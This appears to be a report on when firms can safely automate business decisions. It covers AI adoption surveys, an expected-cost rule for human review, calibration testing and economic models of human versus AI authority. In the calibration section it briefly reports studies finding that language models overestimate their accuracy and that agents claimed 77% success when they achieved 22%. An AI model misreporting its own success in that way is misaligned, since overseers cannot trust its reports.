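In the European Union, the share of firms with at least 10 staff that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). National shares range from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

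These statistics can include a firm just because one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot. One category in Eurostat's list of AI technologies seems closer to the subject, and EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* quotes it as "technologies automating different workflows or assisting in decision making". This category covers both automated execution and decision proposals, so its total doesn't show how many firms use each.

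The Census Bureau's extra questions on AI, asked between November 2025 and February 2026, come closer to measuring this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks. About 18% of US firms used AI at the time, so at most about a third of those, or about 6% of all US firms, used it to replace a task or create a new one. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. About 117,000 businesses answered, but the response rate was only around 10%, and firms interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

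The same answers suggest that many firms overlook their older software when they report AI use. Firms reported using AI least in distribution, production and sourcing, which include automatic stock ordering. A company that automated its ordering twenty years ago may not call the program AI or report that AI has replaced anyone's task.

### Usage data from an AI developer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, classifies samples of its users' conversations as automated or augmented. According to its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), a conversation is automated if the user hands over a task with little or no further input. This includes one-off instructions such as "translate this document" and exchanges in which the user comes back to ask for changes. In augmented conversations, the user works with the model, for instance to learn something or check a draft.

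According to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, 52% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, were augmented and 45% were automated in November 2025. The augmented share was 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. The June edition does not give a newer overall share.

The 45% is not a share of business decisions. Someone who asks Claude to translate a supplier's contract still has to decide whether to sign it. The conversations also include personal ones, which made up 42% of those on Claude.ai in February.

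Companies that build Claude into their own software connect to it through a programming interface, and this traffic is a better place to look for automated execution. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that users of the interface were far more likely to give the model an instruction and let it work without further input. Two types of work at least doubled their share of this traffic between November and February. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was trading and market operations, such as monitoring positions and proposing specific investments. But a proposed investment may still go to a trader for approval, and the traffic doesn't show whether it did. Automated use as a whole fell sharply in this traffic over the same months, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified.

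The June report also shows that people delegate more of the same work when the product encourages it. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, a tool for longer tasks that the model carries out itself, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt. On Anthropic's autonomy scale of 1 to 5, the model averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and a gap remained when both products ran the same model.

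### Where execution was automatic before language models

Much older kinds of system probably make most of the decisions that software carries out alone. When a customer pays by card, the shop's terminal sends a request to the bank that issued the card. The bank's software estimates the chance of fraud, compares it with a threshold like the one in the earlier example, and approves or refuses the payment while the customer waits. People usually become involved afterwards, when a customer complains about a refusal or an investigator looks into a suspicious pattern.

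Lenders have long used credit scores to automate some of their decisions. A program turns an applicant's income, debts and repayment history into a score. The lender can have the software accept everyone above one score, refuse everyone below another, and send those in between to an employee. The wider the middle band, the more applications employees decide. A lender might have almost no middle band for a store card and send every mortgage application to a person.

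Online advertising leaves no time for a person to approve each bid. While a web page loads, an exchange offers the empty advertising space to many advertisers at once, their programs submit bids, and the winner's advertisement appears. The advertiser's staff choose the audience, the budget and the highest acceptable bid beforehand, and study the results afterward.

Stock replenishment can involve so many orders that it is impractical for a person to approve each one. Alibaba's system, described earlier, covers more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. At ten seconds each, reviewing a million proposals once would take a person about 2,800 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

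Securities trading uses automation in two different ways. A fund manager who decides to buy 500,000 shares may hand the order to a program that splits it into hundreds of small purchases over the day to avoid pushing up the price. The manager makes the investment decision, and the program decides the timing and size of every purchase. Other firms use programs that also choose what to buy and sell, within limits on how much they may hold or lose. Both kinds of firm would answer yes to a survey that asked whether their trading is "automated".

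### Why the figures disagree

The word "decision" has no agreed unit. An invented retailer makes three kinds of decision in a week:

| Decision | Number per week | Value of each | How it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an advertising slot | 2,000,000 | €0.002 | Software alone |
| Order a product | 50,000 | €40 | Software, unless a buyer cancels |
| Sign a supply contract | 10 | €800,000 | People |

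Software carries out about 98% of this retailer's decisions, but only 0.04% by value, if stock orders don't count as automated because a buyer can cancel them. If they do count, the figures rise to almost 100% and 20%. An executive asked whether the company as a whole automates decisions would probably just answer "yes".

Surveys of AI use differ even more, partly because they count different things. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three US surveys from late 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work. In a survey of senior executives, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the labour force.

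Allen thinks surveys of AI use probably differ mainly because they sample different groups and count different things. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. If only those firms used AI, a survey that counted firms could correctly report a rate of 0.9%, and one that counted workers by whether their employer uses AI could correctly report 56%.

This can't be the whole explanation, because weighting the Census Bureau's own figures by employment raises the rate from 18% to only 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Allen suggests that executives may also know more about their firms than the people who fill in the Census form, about 10% of whom answer that they don't know. Executives may also feel pressure to report that they use AI, and the use they report can be slight. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026),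 a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms actively use AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and in September 2025 about 12% of large firms said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 the figure was around 30%. Some of this increase may be real growth, but a firm that used AI only in its accounts department could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the form has used the term "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison points out that this change may also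 affect the answers.

### Forecasts of automated decisions

The research and advisory company Gartner predicted in June 2025 that AI agents would augment or automate half of business decisions by 2027, and the consultancy Deloitte repeats this forecast in its 2026 report on workforce trends. The forecast will be hard to check, because somebody would first have to count all business decisions. It is also much easier to meet because it includes augmented decisions as well as automated ones. In Deloitte's survey, 60% of executives already use AI regularly to support their decisions, so a generous count of augmented decisions could reach half without software carrying out any more decisions than it does now.

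Firms' short-term forecasts of their own AI use have been fairly close to the actual figures. At the start of 2025, around 9% of US firms planned to use AI within six months, and Allen found that actual use by the end of June was in line with this. In spring 2026, firms' answers pointed to a rate of about 22% by the autumn, and the actual figure was 24.6%. In the 451 Research survey, another 43% of organisations intend to adopt AI for decision optimisation within 12 months, which would raise the total from 46% to 89% by early 2027. Even then, all of these organisations could still have people approve every proposal.

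## Which decisions can a firm safely automate from end to end?

A firm can let a system act alone when reviewing its proposals would cost more than the errors the reviews would prevent. To judge this, the firm needs a reliable estimate of how often the system is right and how much harm an error does. Frequent, reversible, low-stakes decisions usually pass this test. The test works less well when errors are rare but ruinous, or when one fault can cause thousands of bad decisions at once.

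### The expected-cost rule

Suppose an insurer's system proposes whether to pay each claim for lost baggage. Let p be the probability that a proposal is right, C the cost of an error, r the cost of a review, and h the share of errors that a reviewer corrects. If the system acts alone, the expected cost of a claim is (1 − p)C. If an employee reviews the claim first, the insurer pays r, and the errors that the employee misses cost (1 − p)(1 − h)C. Acting alone is therefore at least as cheap when

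(1 − p)hC ≤ r

The left side is the expected value of what a review would correct. Solving for p gives a confidence threshold of 1 − r/(hC). The system should act alone when its probability of being right is above this threshold.

If a review costs €5, an error costs €200 and reviewers correct half of the errors, the threshold is 95%. The costs for 1,000 claims show why:

| Proposals that are right | System acts alone | Employee reviews every claim |
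|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20,000 | €15,000 |
| 95% | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| 97% | €6,000 | €8,000 |

For a house fire, where an error might cost €20,000, the threshold rises to 99.95%, or one error in 2,000 claims.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a reviewer who never makes mistakes. With such a reviewer, the baggage threshold would be 97.5%. It is lower with real reviewers because their reviews are worth less, so the lower threshold is not evidence of a better system. If reviewers corrected no errors, an insurer following the rule would stop paying for reviews however bad the proposals were. The insurer should then consider a third option that the rule does not cover, such as having employees decide without a proposal.

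Reviewers also replace some good proposals with worse decisions, for reasons that the next section explains. If they spoil a share s of the good ones, and each spoiled proposal costs as much as an error, the condition becomes

(1 − p)hC ≤ r + psC

With s at 2%, the threshold for baggage claims falls from 95% to about 91%. For the €20,000 claims it falls from 99.95% to about 96%, because each correct proposal that reviewers spoil also costs €20,000. However high the stakes, the threshold cannot exceed h/(h + s), which is about 96% here. High stakes therefore justify a review only if the reviewers correct more proposals than they spoil. A firm can check this by keeping the records that *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes, which separately count the errors that reviewers correct, the errors they accept and the correct results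 they change.

A firm can apply the rule to each case instead of automating all of them or none. Suppose the insurer's system is right on 99% of the easier half of claims and 81% of the harder half, or 90% overall. Reviewing only the harder half costs €13,000 per 1,000 claims, compared with €15,000 for reviewing everything and €20,000 for reviewing nothing.

The threshold can also depend on what the system proposes. If wrongly paying a claim costs €200 but wrongly refusing one costs €1,000 in complaints and lost customers, the system should need 95% confidence to pay and 99% to refuse. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that no single threshold can account for such a difference in costs. It also shows that a firm with limited time for reviews should start with the cases where a review saves the most, so each additional review saves less than the one before.

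Two systems with nearly the same average accuracy can need different amounts of human review, because a firm may be better able to pick out the wrong answers of one than of the other. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of them and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%.

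### Testing the stated probability

The rule works only if p is correct. A system is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match its results, so that 95% of the proposals it makes with 95% confidence are right. If the insurer's system assigns 95% confidence to claims on which it is right only 90% of the time, it will act without review at an expected cost of €20 a claim, when a review would reduce this to €15.

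To test calibration, a firm takes cases with known outcomes, groups them by the confidence the system assigned, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share the system got right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Suppose a system assigns 95% confidence to 600 claims and gets 93% of them right, and assigns 80% confidence to 400 claims and gets 70% right. The gaps are 2 and 10 points, and the expected calibration error is 5.2 points.

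A calibrated system can still be useless for choosing which cases to review. If it is right on 80% of claims and states 80% confidence for every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but all the claims look equally risky. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures discrimination, which is how often a successful case gets a higher stated confidence than a failed one. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

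Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved in a simulated customer service test, though that test had only 26 tasks. It did not improve in a test of general assistant work, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

An accurate average can also hide large errors on particular types of decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behaviour. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. In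 *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents based on Gemini estimated after finishing their work that they had succeeded 77% of the time, but they had succeeded only 22% of the time. A firm therefore has to test a model on the type of decision it wants to automate.

A firm also shouldn't let the model set the threshold for acting rather than escalating. In the same tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, with no information about costs, GPT-5-mini acted more often than it escalated once its accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only above about 91%. When GPT-5-mini was told that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, and was given more room to reason, it chose correctly between the two in 87% of cases, up from 65%. An ordinary program that compares a tested probability with a threshold would make this choice correctly every time.

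Developers can improve calibration after training a model. *Beveridge* (Jothi, 2026) describes a small model for narrow decisions about documents, such as whether an invoice exceeds a limit. The developer divided the model's raw scores by constants chosen on separate cases, which made most of its probabilities less extreme. On the developer's own test of computer-generated documents, the model could decide 76% of cases alone with 95% accuracy. None of the five general language models tested could decide any share of cases alone at that accuracy, although the best was right on 91.1% of all cases, close to the small model's 93.0%. Jothi attributes the general models' failure to how they report confidence. They had to answer with little or no reasoning, so the test may underrate them.

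High thresholds require a lot of evidence. Lonkar shows that after n independent cases without an error, a firm can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Showing that it is below 5%, as the baggage claims require, takes 59 cases without an error. Showing that it is below 0.05%, the limit for the €20,000 claims, takes about 6,000. An insurer that handles 300 such claims a year would need 20 years without an error, by which time both the claims and the software would have changed. Cases that resemble each other, such as invoices from one supplier, provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

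Even a well-tested threshold can fail when conditions change. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of questions and applied them to another. For two of the models, the old threshold let no answers through, and the paper concludes that a new setting needs fresh examples. That failure was on the side of caution, but the insurer's system might fail in the other direction. After an airline changes its baggage rules, the system might still report 97% confidence while its accuracy drops to 80%.

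For this reason, banks and insurers often start with a narrow group of simple cases and add more as the system proves accurate. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells software for financial decisions, described this practice to Mills (2026) in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* He warned that the share of cases handled without a person can rise while the business gets worse, because the system is approving bad loans or paying claims it shouldn't. A firm can always raise that share by lowering the threshold, so the share is a poor measure of success.

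### The conditions that practitioners name

In the 451 Research report, Roy considers decisions safe to automate if they are simple, frequent, low-risk and usually reversible. Examples include ordering stock from a forecast, approving expense claims below a set amount, and adding servers when demand rises. Most conditions that practitioners and researchers name correspond to a term in the rule.

To estimate p, a firm needs a clear objective and a measurable outcome. If managers disagree about which expense claims are legitimate, the firm cannot test how often the system is right. The outcome may also stay hidden, as when a bank refuses a loan and never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

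Urgency raises r, because the cost of a review includes the delay as well as the employee's time. If waiting for a reviewer loses the firm a sale worth €20, r rises from €5 to €25 and the threshold in the baggage example drops from 95% to 75%. This is one reason banks don't have employees approve card payments.

A firm can keep C low by limiting the harm an error can do, for example with a maximum payment. C is also lower when errors can be reversed. If the insurer notices 90% of its errors and can undo each of those for €10, while the rest still cost €200, the average error costs €29 and the threshold falls to about 66%. But a firm can only reverse an error that somebody notices. A customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refused will probably complain, while one who received too much probably won't. Some actions, such as emailing confidential data to the wrong person, are impossible to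 undo.

Volume determines whether the system is worth building, even though the rule compares costs for only a single case. At 97% accuracy, automation saves the insurer €2 per baggage claim. If the system costs €50,000 a year, the insurer needs 25,000 claims a year to break even. A high volume also gives the insurer the cases it needs to test p.

Roy rules out full automation for decisions that affect a person's rights, livelihood or health. The rule alone doesn't exclude these decisions, because a firm may count only its own losses in C. Wrongly refusing a mortgage might cost a bank a few thousand euros in profit and prevent the applicant from buying a home. The firm has to decide, within legal limits, how much weight to give such harm.

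### Rare disasters and shared errors

Suppose most of a system's errors cost €100, but one in 10,000 costs €1 million. The average cost per error is about €200, so the rule sets the same threshold as for an ordinary baggage claim. A large insurer could absorb an occasional €1 million loss, but a small one might go bankrupt before its losses averaged out.

Firms therefore need a separate limit on severe losses. Chatrath and colleagues' method can include one, such as a limit on the average loss in the worst cases. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time could still have a good average. Lonkar sets a maximum error rate for each critical item, such as the amount or the account number, so that good results on other items can't make up for too many errors on that one.

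The rule also assumes that errors occur independently. An insurer with 1,000 baggage claims a day and 95% accuracy would expect about 50 errors and a loss of €10,000 each day. If the system were instead perfect on 19 days out of 20, and a faulty exchange-rate table made all 1,000 payments wrong on the other day, its accuracy and average loss would be the same, but the insurer would lose €200,000 in one day. An employee who reviewed even a few claims that day might spot the pattern and stop the system. The rule leaves out this benefit because it counts only a review's effect on the claim being reviewed.

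Errors can also feed on each other, as when an agent enters a wrong stock figure and later bases its orders on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm from an unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. The best share to leave unreviewed is then

a = (r − e)/(2βe)

when the result lies between 0 and 1. Here e is the expected harm from an unreviewed action before any spread, and β sets how quickly harm grows as more actions go unreviewed. If a review costs €5, e is €1.50 and β is 1.5, the firm should leave about 78% of actions unreviewed. Without the spread, it would save money by reviewing none. With these figures, reviewing the other 22% saves only 11 cents per action compared with full automation, so the result matters mainly where errors spread faster or do more harm.

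Other drawbacks of full automation appear only after years. In *When Not to Automate* (2026), Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica of the bank Santander's AI Lab list four that ordinary calculations omit: lost know-how, fewer people who can step in when systems fail, the expense of restoring human oversight if regulators later demand it, and lost trust. They score each from 0 to 1 and advise against full automation if any score reaches 0.7. The work of a branch adviser whom customers expect to meet in person scores about 0.90 for lost trust, so under their method AI should assist the adviser but not decide. They also warn that a firm can automate a process one harmless step at a time until nobody can run it by hand. The lab's staff agreed the weights behind the scores among themselves, and the cases are stylised, so the method is more useful as a checklist than as evidence about which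 firms did well.

### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

Many firms can't estimate p and C for every type of decision and need a rougher guide. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at the MIT Sloan School of Management, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low if the data clearly determine the answer. Risk is low if a wrong decision does little damage and the firm can reverse it. The briefing's main examples come from the telecommunications company One New Zealand, which was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

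| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One New Zealand | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign | Automate, and have a person watch for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | Automate within guardrails, and have people manage exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Producing ideas and content for campaigns | Let AI experiment, and have people monitor it |
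| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | Let AI support a decision that people lead |

Risk in the matrix corresponds roughly to C in the rule, while high ambiguity means that p is low or that nobody can measure it. The matrix allows automation of some high-risk decisions because a system can reach even a high threshold if the right answer is clear. The matrix omits the cost and quality of reviews, so a firm can't use it to judge whether its reviewers do more good than harm.

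The company's practice does not fit the four types exactly. Its marketing agent turns requests into database queries and cuts the time to select customers by 60%, but employees still check the selection before a campaign starts, even though this is the routine case. In the strategic case, fifteen agents analyse network data and people make the decision, but the company is gradually letting the network agents do more on their own. It tries new agents on small groups of customers first, and each agent has a named owner.

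One New Zealand's leaders decided that its customer service must never get a price wrong. The company's AI agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app. No finite test can prove that a language model will never misstate a price. A firm with such a requirement would do better to have ordinary software copy the price from the price list and to bar the agent from changing it.

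MIT CISR based the matrix on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and One New Zealand approved some of the material about itself. The briefing doesn't compare firms that followed the matrix with firms that didn't. The 60% figures measure how much work the agents do, not how often they are right. The matrix is therefore a reasonable way to start discussing a decision, but a firm still needs its own test results before it removes the person.

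### When the last points of accuracy cost too much

We have treated p as fixed so far, but a firm can often pay to raise it with more data, longer training or a larger model. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models how far a firm should raise it. In the model, the labour saved is proportional to the share of uncertainty about the answer that the AI removes. The cost of removing uncertainty rises steeply, because each improvement needs far more data and computation than the last.

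Here is an invented example of a factory that spends €200,000 a year on inspecting photographs of its products:

| Inspection work the system takes over | Labour saved | Cost of the system | Net saving | Net saving if ten factories share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | €160,000 | €40,000 | €120,000 | €156,000 |
| 90% | €180,000 | €55,000 | €125,000 | €174,500 |
| 100% | €200,000 | €150,000 | €50,000 | €185,000 |

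A factory on its own should stop at 90% automation, because automating the last 10% would save another €20,000 in labour but cost €95,000. If ten factories share that cost, each pays €9,500, and full automation becomes the best choice.

Li and colleagues measured the diminishing returns by training image-recognition models under 80 different settings. For a choice between two categories, their estimates imply that a small model saves 80% of the labour. A model with 20 times as many parameters, trained for five times as many steps, saves 91% but takes about 100 times the training computation. With 500 categories, the same change raises the saving from 35% to 75%. The extra computation therefore saves more labour on complex tasks, though in this case people would still do a quarter of the work.

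They then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, such as checking X-ray images of luggage. If each firm had to develop its own system, automation would be worth its cost for only 10.8% of the wages that computer vision could technically replace. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. If all firms doing the same task shared one system, the figure would be 99.6%, with 95.8 points from full automation.

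Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, but their estimates support this only where firms can't share development costs widely. Firms that buy a ready-made system are closer to the shared case, although each still has to connect the system to its own records and test it on its own decisions. The estimates also cover only computer vision, and they take the accuracy each task requires from a late-2023 survey. In the model, "full automation" means matching employees' usual error rate. A firm whose employees make costly mistakes may want a more accurate system, but the model assigns no value to the extra accuracy.

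## In theory, when does a manager's involvement improve the decision?

The expected-cost rule uses the share of errors that a reviewer corrects and the share of good proposals that she spoils, but it doesn't explain what determines either share. Two economic models help to explain this. In the first, the manager has useful information but combines it badly with the AI's. In the second, she would use information perfectly but may not make the effort to get any.

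### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a buyer wants to predict how far next month's demand for a product will differ from its usual level. Measured in hundreds of units, the difference has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. She reads a market report that estimates demand at 200 units above normal, with an error variance of 1. Because the two variances are equal, she should give the report and the usual level equal weight and expect (0 + 200)/2 = 100 extra units. Her expected squared error is then 0.50.

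An AI has read the same report and also predicts 200 extra units. If the buyer treats this as independent confirmation, she averages three figures and expects (0 + 200 + 200)/3 = 133 extra units. This gives the report two thirds of the weight, so her expected squared error is (1/3)² + (2/3)², or 0.56. She would have decided better without the AI, even though it passed the report on correctly. If the AI had used a separate report of the same quality, averaging the three figures would have been right, and her expected squared error would have been 0.33.

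Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build their model around this habit. Its name is correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest on shared evidence. They split the effect of AI assistance into two parts:

gain from assistance = marginal value of the AI's information − penalty for misusing it

The marginal value is how much the manager's expected error would fall if she combined the AI's information with her own in the best possible way. The penalty is the extra error from using it any other way. With the shared report, the marginal value is 0 and the penalty is 0.06. With the separate report, the marginal value is 0.17 and the penalty is 0.

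A firm can't learn an AI's marginal value by testing it on its own. Amin and colleagues show this with a rare disease, and their figures also work for fraud. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and an investigator and an AI system, using separate evidence, each flag 70% of frauds and 1% of honest payments. After one flag, the chance of fraud is only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify blocking the payment. After both flag it, the chance is 83%, so each source might be useful only in combination with the other. But an accurate AI that summarises documents the investigator has already read adds almost nothing to her decision.

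### Three patterns of overlap

In the model, the information relevant to a decision is a large pool of small clues. Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the manager also has. If the AI uses 50 clues and the manager has 30 of them, λ is 60%.

The strength of a source is its precision, τ, which is one divided by its error variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, τ_H that of the manager's own information and τ_A that of the AI's. A manager who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

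1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error the manager would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. Her error without the AI is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI's error without her is 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). In the table, τ₀ and τ_H are both 1.

| Overlap | AI's precision | Manager alone | AI alone | Manager with AI | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
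| 25% | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.475 | Manager with AI |
| 25% | 3 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.260 | AI alone |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | Manager alone |
| 60% | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | Manager with AI |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | AI alone |
| 85% | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.531 | Manager alone |
| 85% | 1.1 | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.517 | AI alone |

When overlap is below half, even a weak AI helps the manager, because most of its information is new to her. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI does slight harm, a better one helps, and an even better one should decide alone. High overlap begins at 1/2 + τ_H/[2(τ₀ + τ_H)], which is 75% here. Above that point, whichever of the two is better should always decide alone.

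### Why automation wins in this model

All three patterns end with the AI deciding alone. A strong AI's figure already reflects many of the manager's clues. When she adds her own figure at full weight, those clues count too heavily in the decision, and this eventually does more harm than her remaining private knowledge does good.

A manager who combined the sources perfectly would never do worse than the AI. At 25% overlap and an AI precision of 3, her error would be 0.245, compared with 0.250 for the AI alone. Automation therefore does better in the model because people misuse the AI, not because they have nothing to add. However, this gain is tiny and might not be worth her time, which the model does not count.

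Amin and colleagues call automation inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, but this also requires the AI to have access to enough information. Suppose there are 100 clues. The buyer knows 50, and the AI can reach only 40, including 10 that she also knows. Even when the AI uses all 40, its precision is 0.8, far below the 2.56 at which it should decide alone. Together, the buyer and the AI have an error of 0.41, compared with 0.50 for the buyer alone and 0.56 for the AI alone. The shop owner who hears about a school fair from her customers has information that the AI can't reach until someone enters the fair in a calendar that the software reads.

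Improving the AI doesn't by itself reduce the overlap. If the AI draws more clues at random from the same pool, the proportion that the manager already knows stays the same. The overlap changes when the firm connects a new source of data or the manager starts looking at different things. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss. For example, a firm could train its system on the errors in the buyer's past forecasts. The firm could also design the screen to separate new evidence from evidence she has already seen.

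### Formal and real authority

In the information model, the manager has her knowledge without having to gather it. In practice, she has to call suppliers, visit shops and read contracts, and she may not bother if a system seems to have the answer.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies this problem for a boss and a subordinate. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A boss who hasn't looked into a matter should usually accept an informed subordinate's proposal if their interests are close enough, because an alternative chosen without information would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, while the boss keeps formal authority.

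Software can acquire real authority in the same way. A shop owner who approves 400 orders without reading them still has decision authority, but the system controls what the shop buys. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system can also gain this control by selecting the options and framing the trade-offs. An owner who carefully compares the three suppliers on her screen will not choose a fourth that the system left out.

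Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority. They also describe an arrangement close to supervision by exception, in which the subordinate acts without approval and the boss can reverse the action at a cost. If a reversal costs €500, a boss who finds an option worth €300 more will not step in, because the gain must exceed €500. She keeps more control than under full delegation, and the subordinate has more reason to show initiative than if every proposal needed approval.

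A manager's involvement can reduce a subordinate's initiative. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less to gain from investigating, so he can end up poorly informed when his manager is well informed.

### Why a better AI can lower profit

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapted this model by replacing the boss's own investigation with an AI system. Suppose a retail chain is choosing a promotion. Most possible promotions would lose money, so picking one blindly is worse than running none, which earns zero. The best promotion for the firm earns it B and gives the manager a private benefit of βb, such as recognition or an easy workload. The manager's favourite earns the firm αB and gives her b. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean the firm's and the manager's interests are closer.

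The manager's effort, e, is the probability that she finds out what the promotions are worth, and it has a personal cost of g(e). The AI's capability, E, is the probability that it finds out, at no extra cost. When it does, it proposes the promotion that is best for the firm. If the manager has authority, she runs her favourite when she has found it and otherwise accepts the AI's proposal, if there is one. If the AI has authority, the firm runs the AI's choice and uses the manager's suggestion only when the AI has found nothing.

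| | Manager has authority | AI has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's payoff | eαB + (1 − e)EB | EB + (1 − E)eαB |
| Manager's payoff | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |
| Manager's effort | g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b | g′(e) = (1 − E)b |

In the last row, the manager increases her effort until the burden of a little more would equal its benefit to her. When the AI has authority, her findings are used only if the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. When she has authority, her findings are always used, but she loses less by not looking because she can fall back on the AI's proposal, which is worth Eβb to her. A better AI reduces her effort in both cases, but more when the AI has authority. Athey and colleagues compare this to a driver who is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

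With α = 0.8, β = 0.5, B = b = 1 and an effort cost of e²/2, the manager's effort is 1 − E/2 when she has authority and 1 − E when the AI has it.

| AI capability | Effort, manager's authority | Firm's payoff | Effort, AI's authority | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.800 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.50 | 0.700 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.765 | 0.30 | 0.772 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.845 | 0.10 | 0.908 |

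Without AI, the manager investigates fully and the firm always earns 0.8. With an AI of capability 0.5 and the manager in charge, she finds her favourite only 75% of the time, which is worth 0.6 to the firm. The AI finds a promotion in half of the remaining cases, which adds 0.125 and brings the total to 0.725. In the other 12.5% of cases, neither finds anything and the firm runs no promotion. The AI's proposals are better for the firm than the manager's, but not by enough to make up for her reduced effort. The manager is slightly better off, with a payoff of 0.53 instead of 0.50, because she works less.

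The AI should have authority over the manager once its capability passes 2/3, but the firm would still do better without AI until capability passes 0.75. These figures come from the payoff equations. The paper's shortcut condition would favour AI authority at every capability in this example, but it appears to invert both the ratio of the two efforts and an exponent.

The result depends heavily on how far the firm can trust the manager. If her favourite promotion earned the firm less than about 0.67, rather than the 0.8 assumed here, the firm would do better giving authority to the AI at any capability level, because the manager's extra effort would go into finding promotions that suit her.

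### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues derive four types of AI, based on who has authority and whether the firm gains from making the AI as good as possible.

| | Firm wants the best AI | Firm wants a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI has authority | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Manager has authority | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

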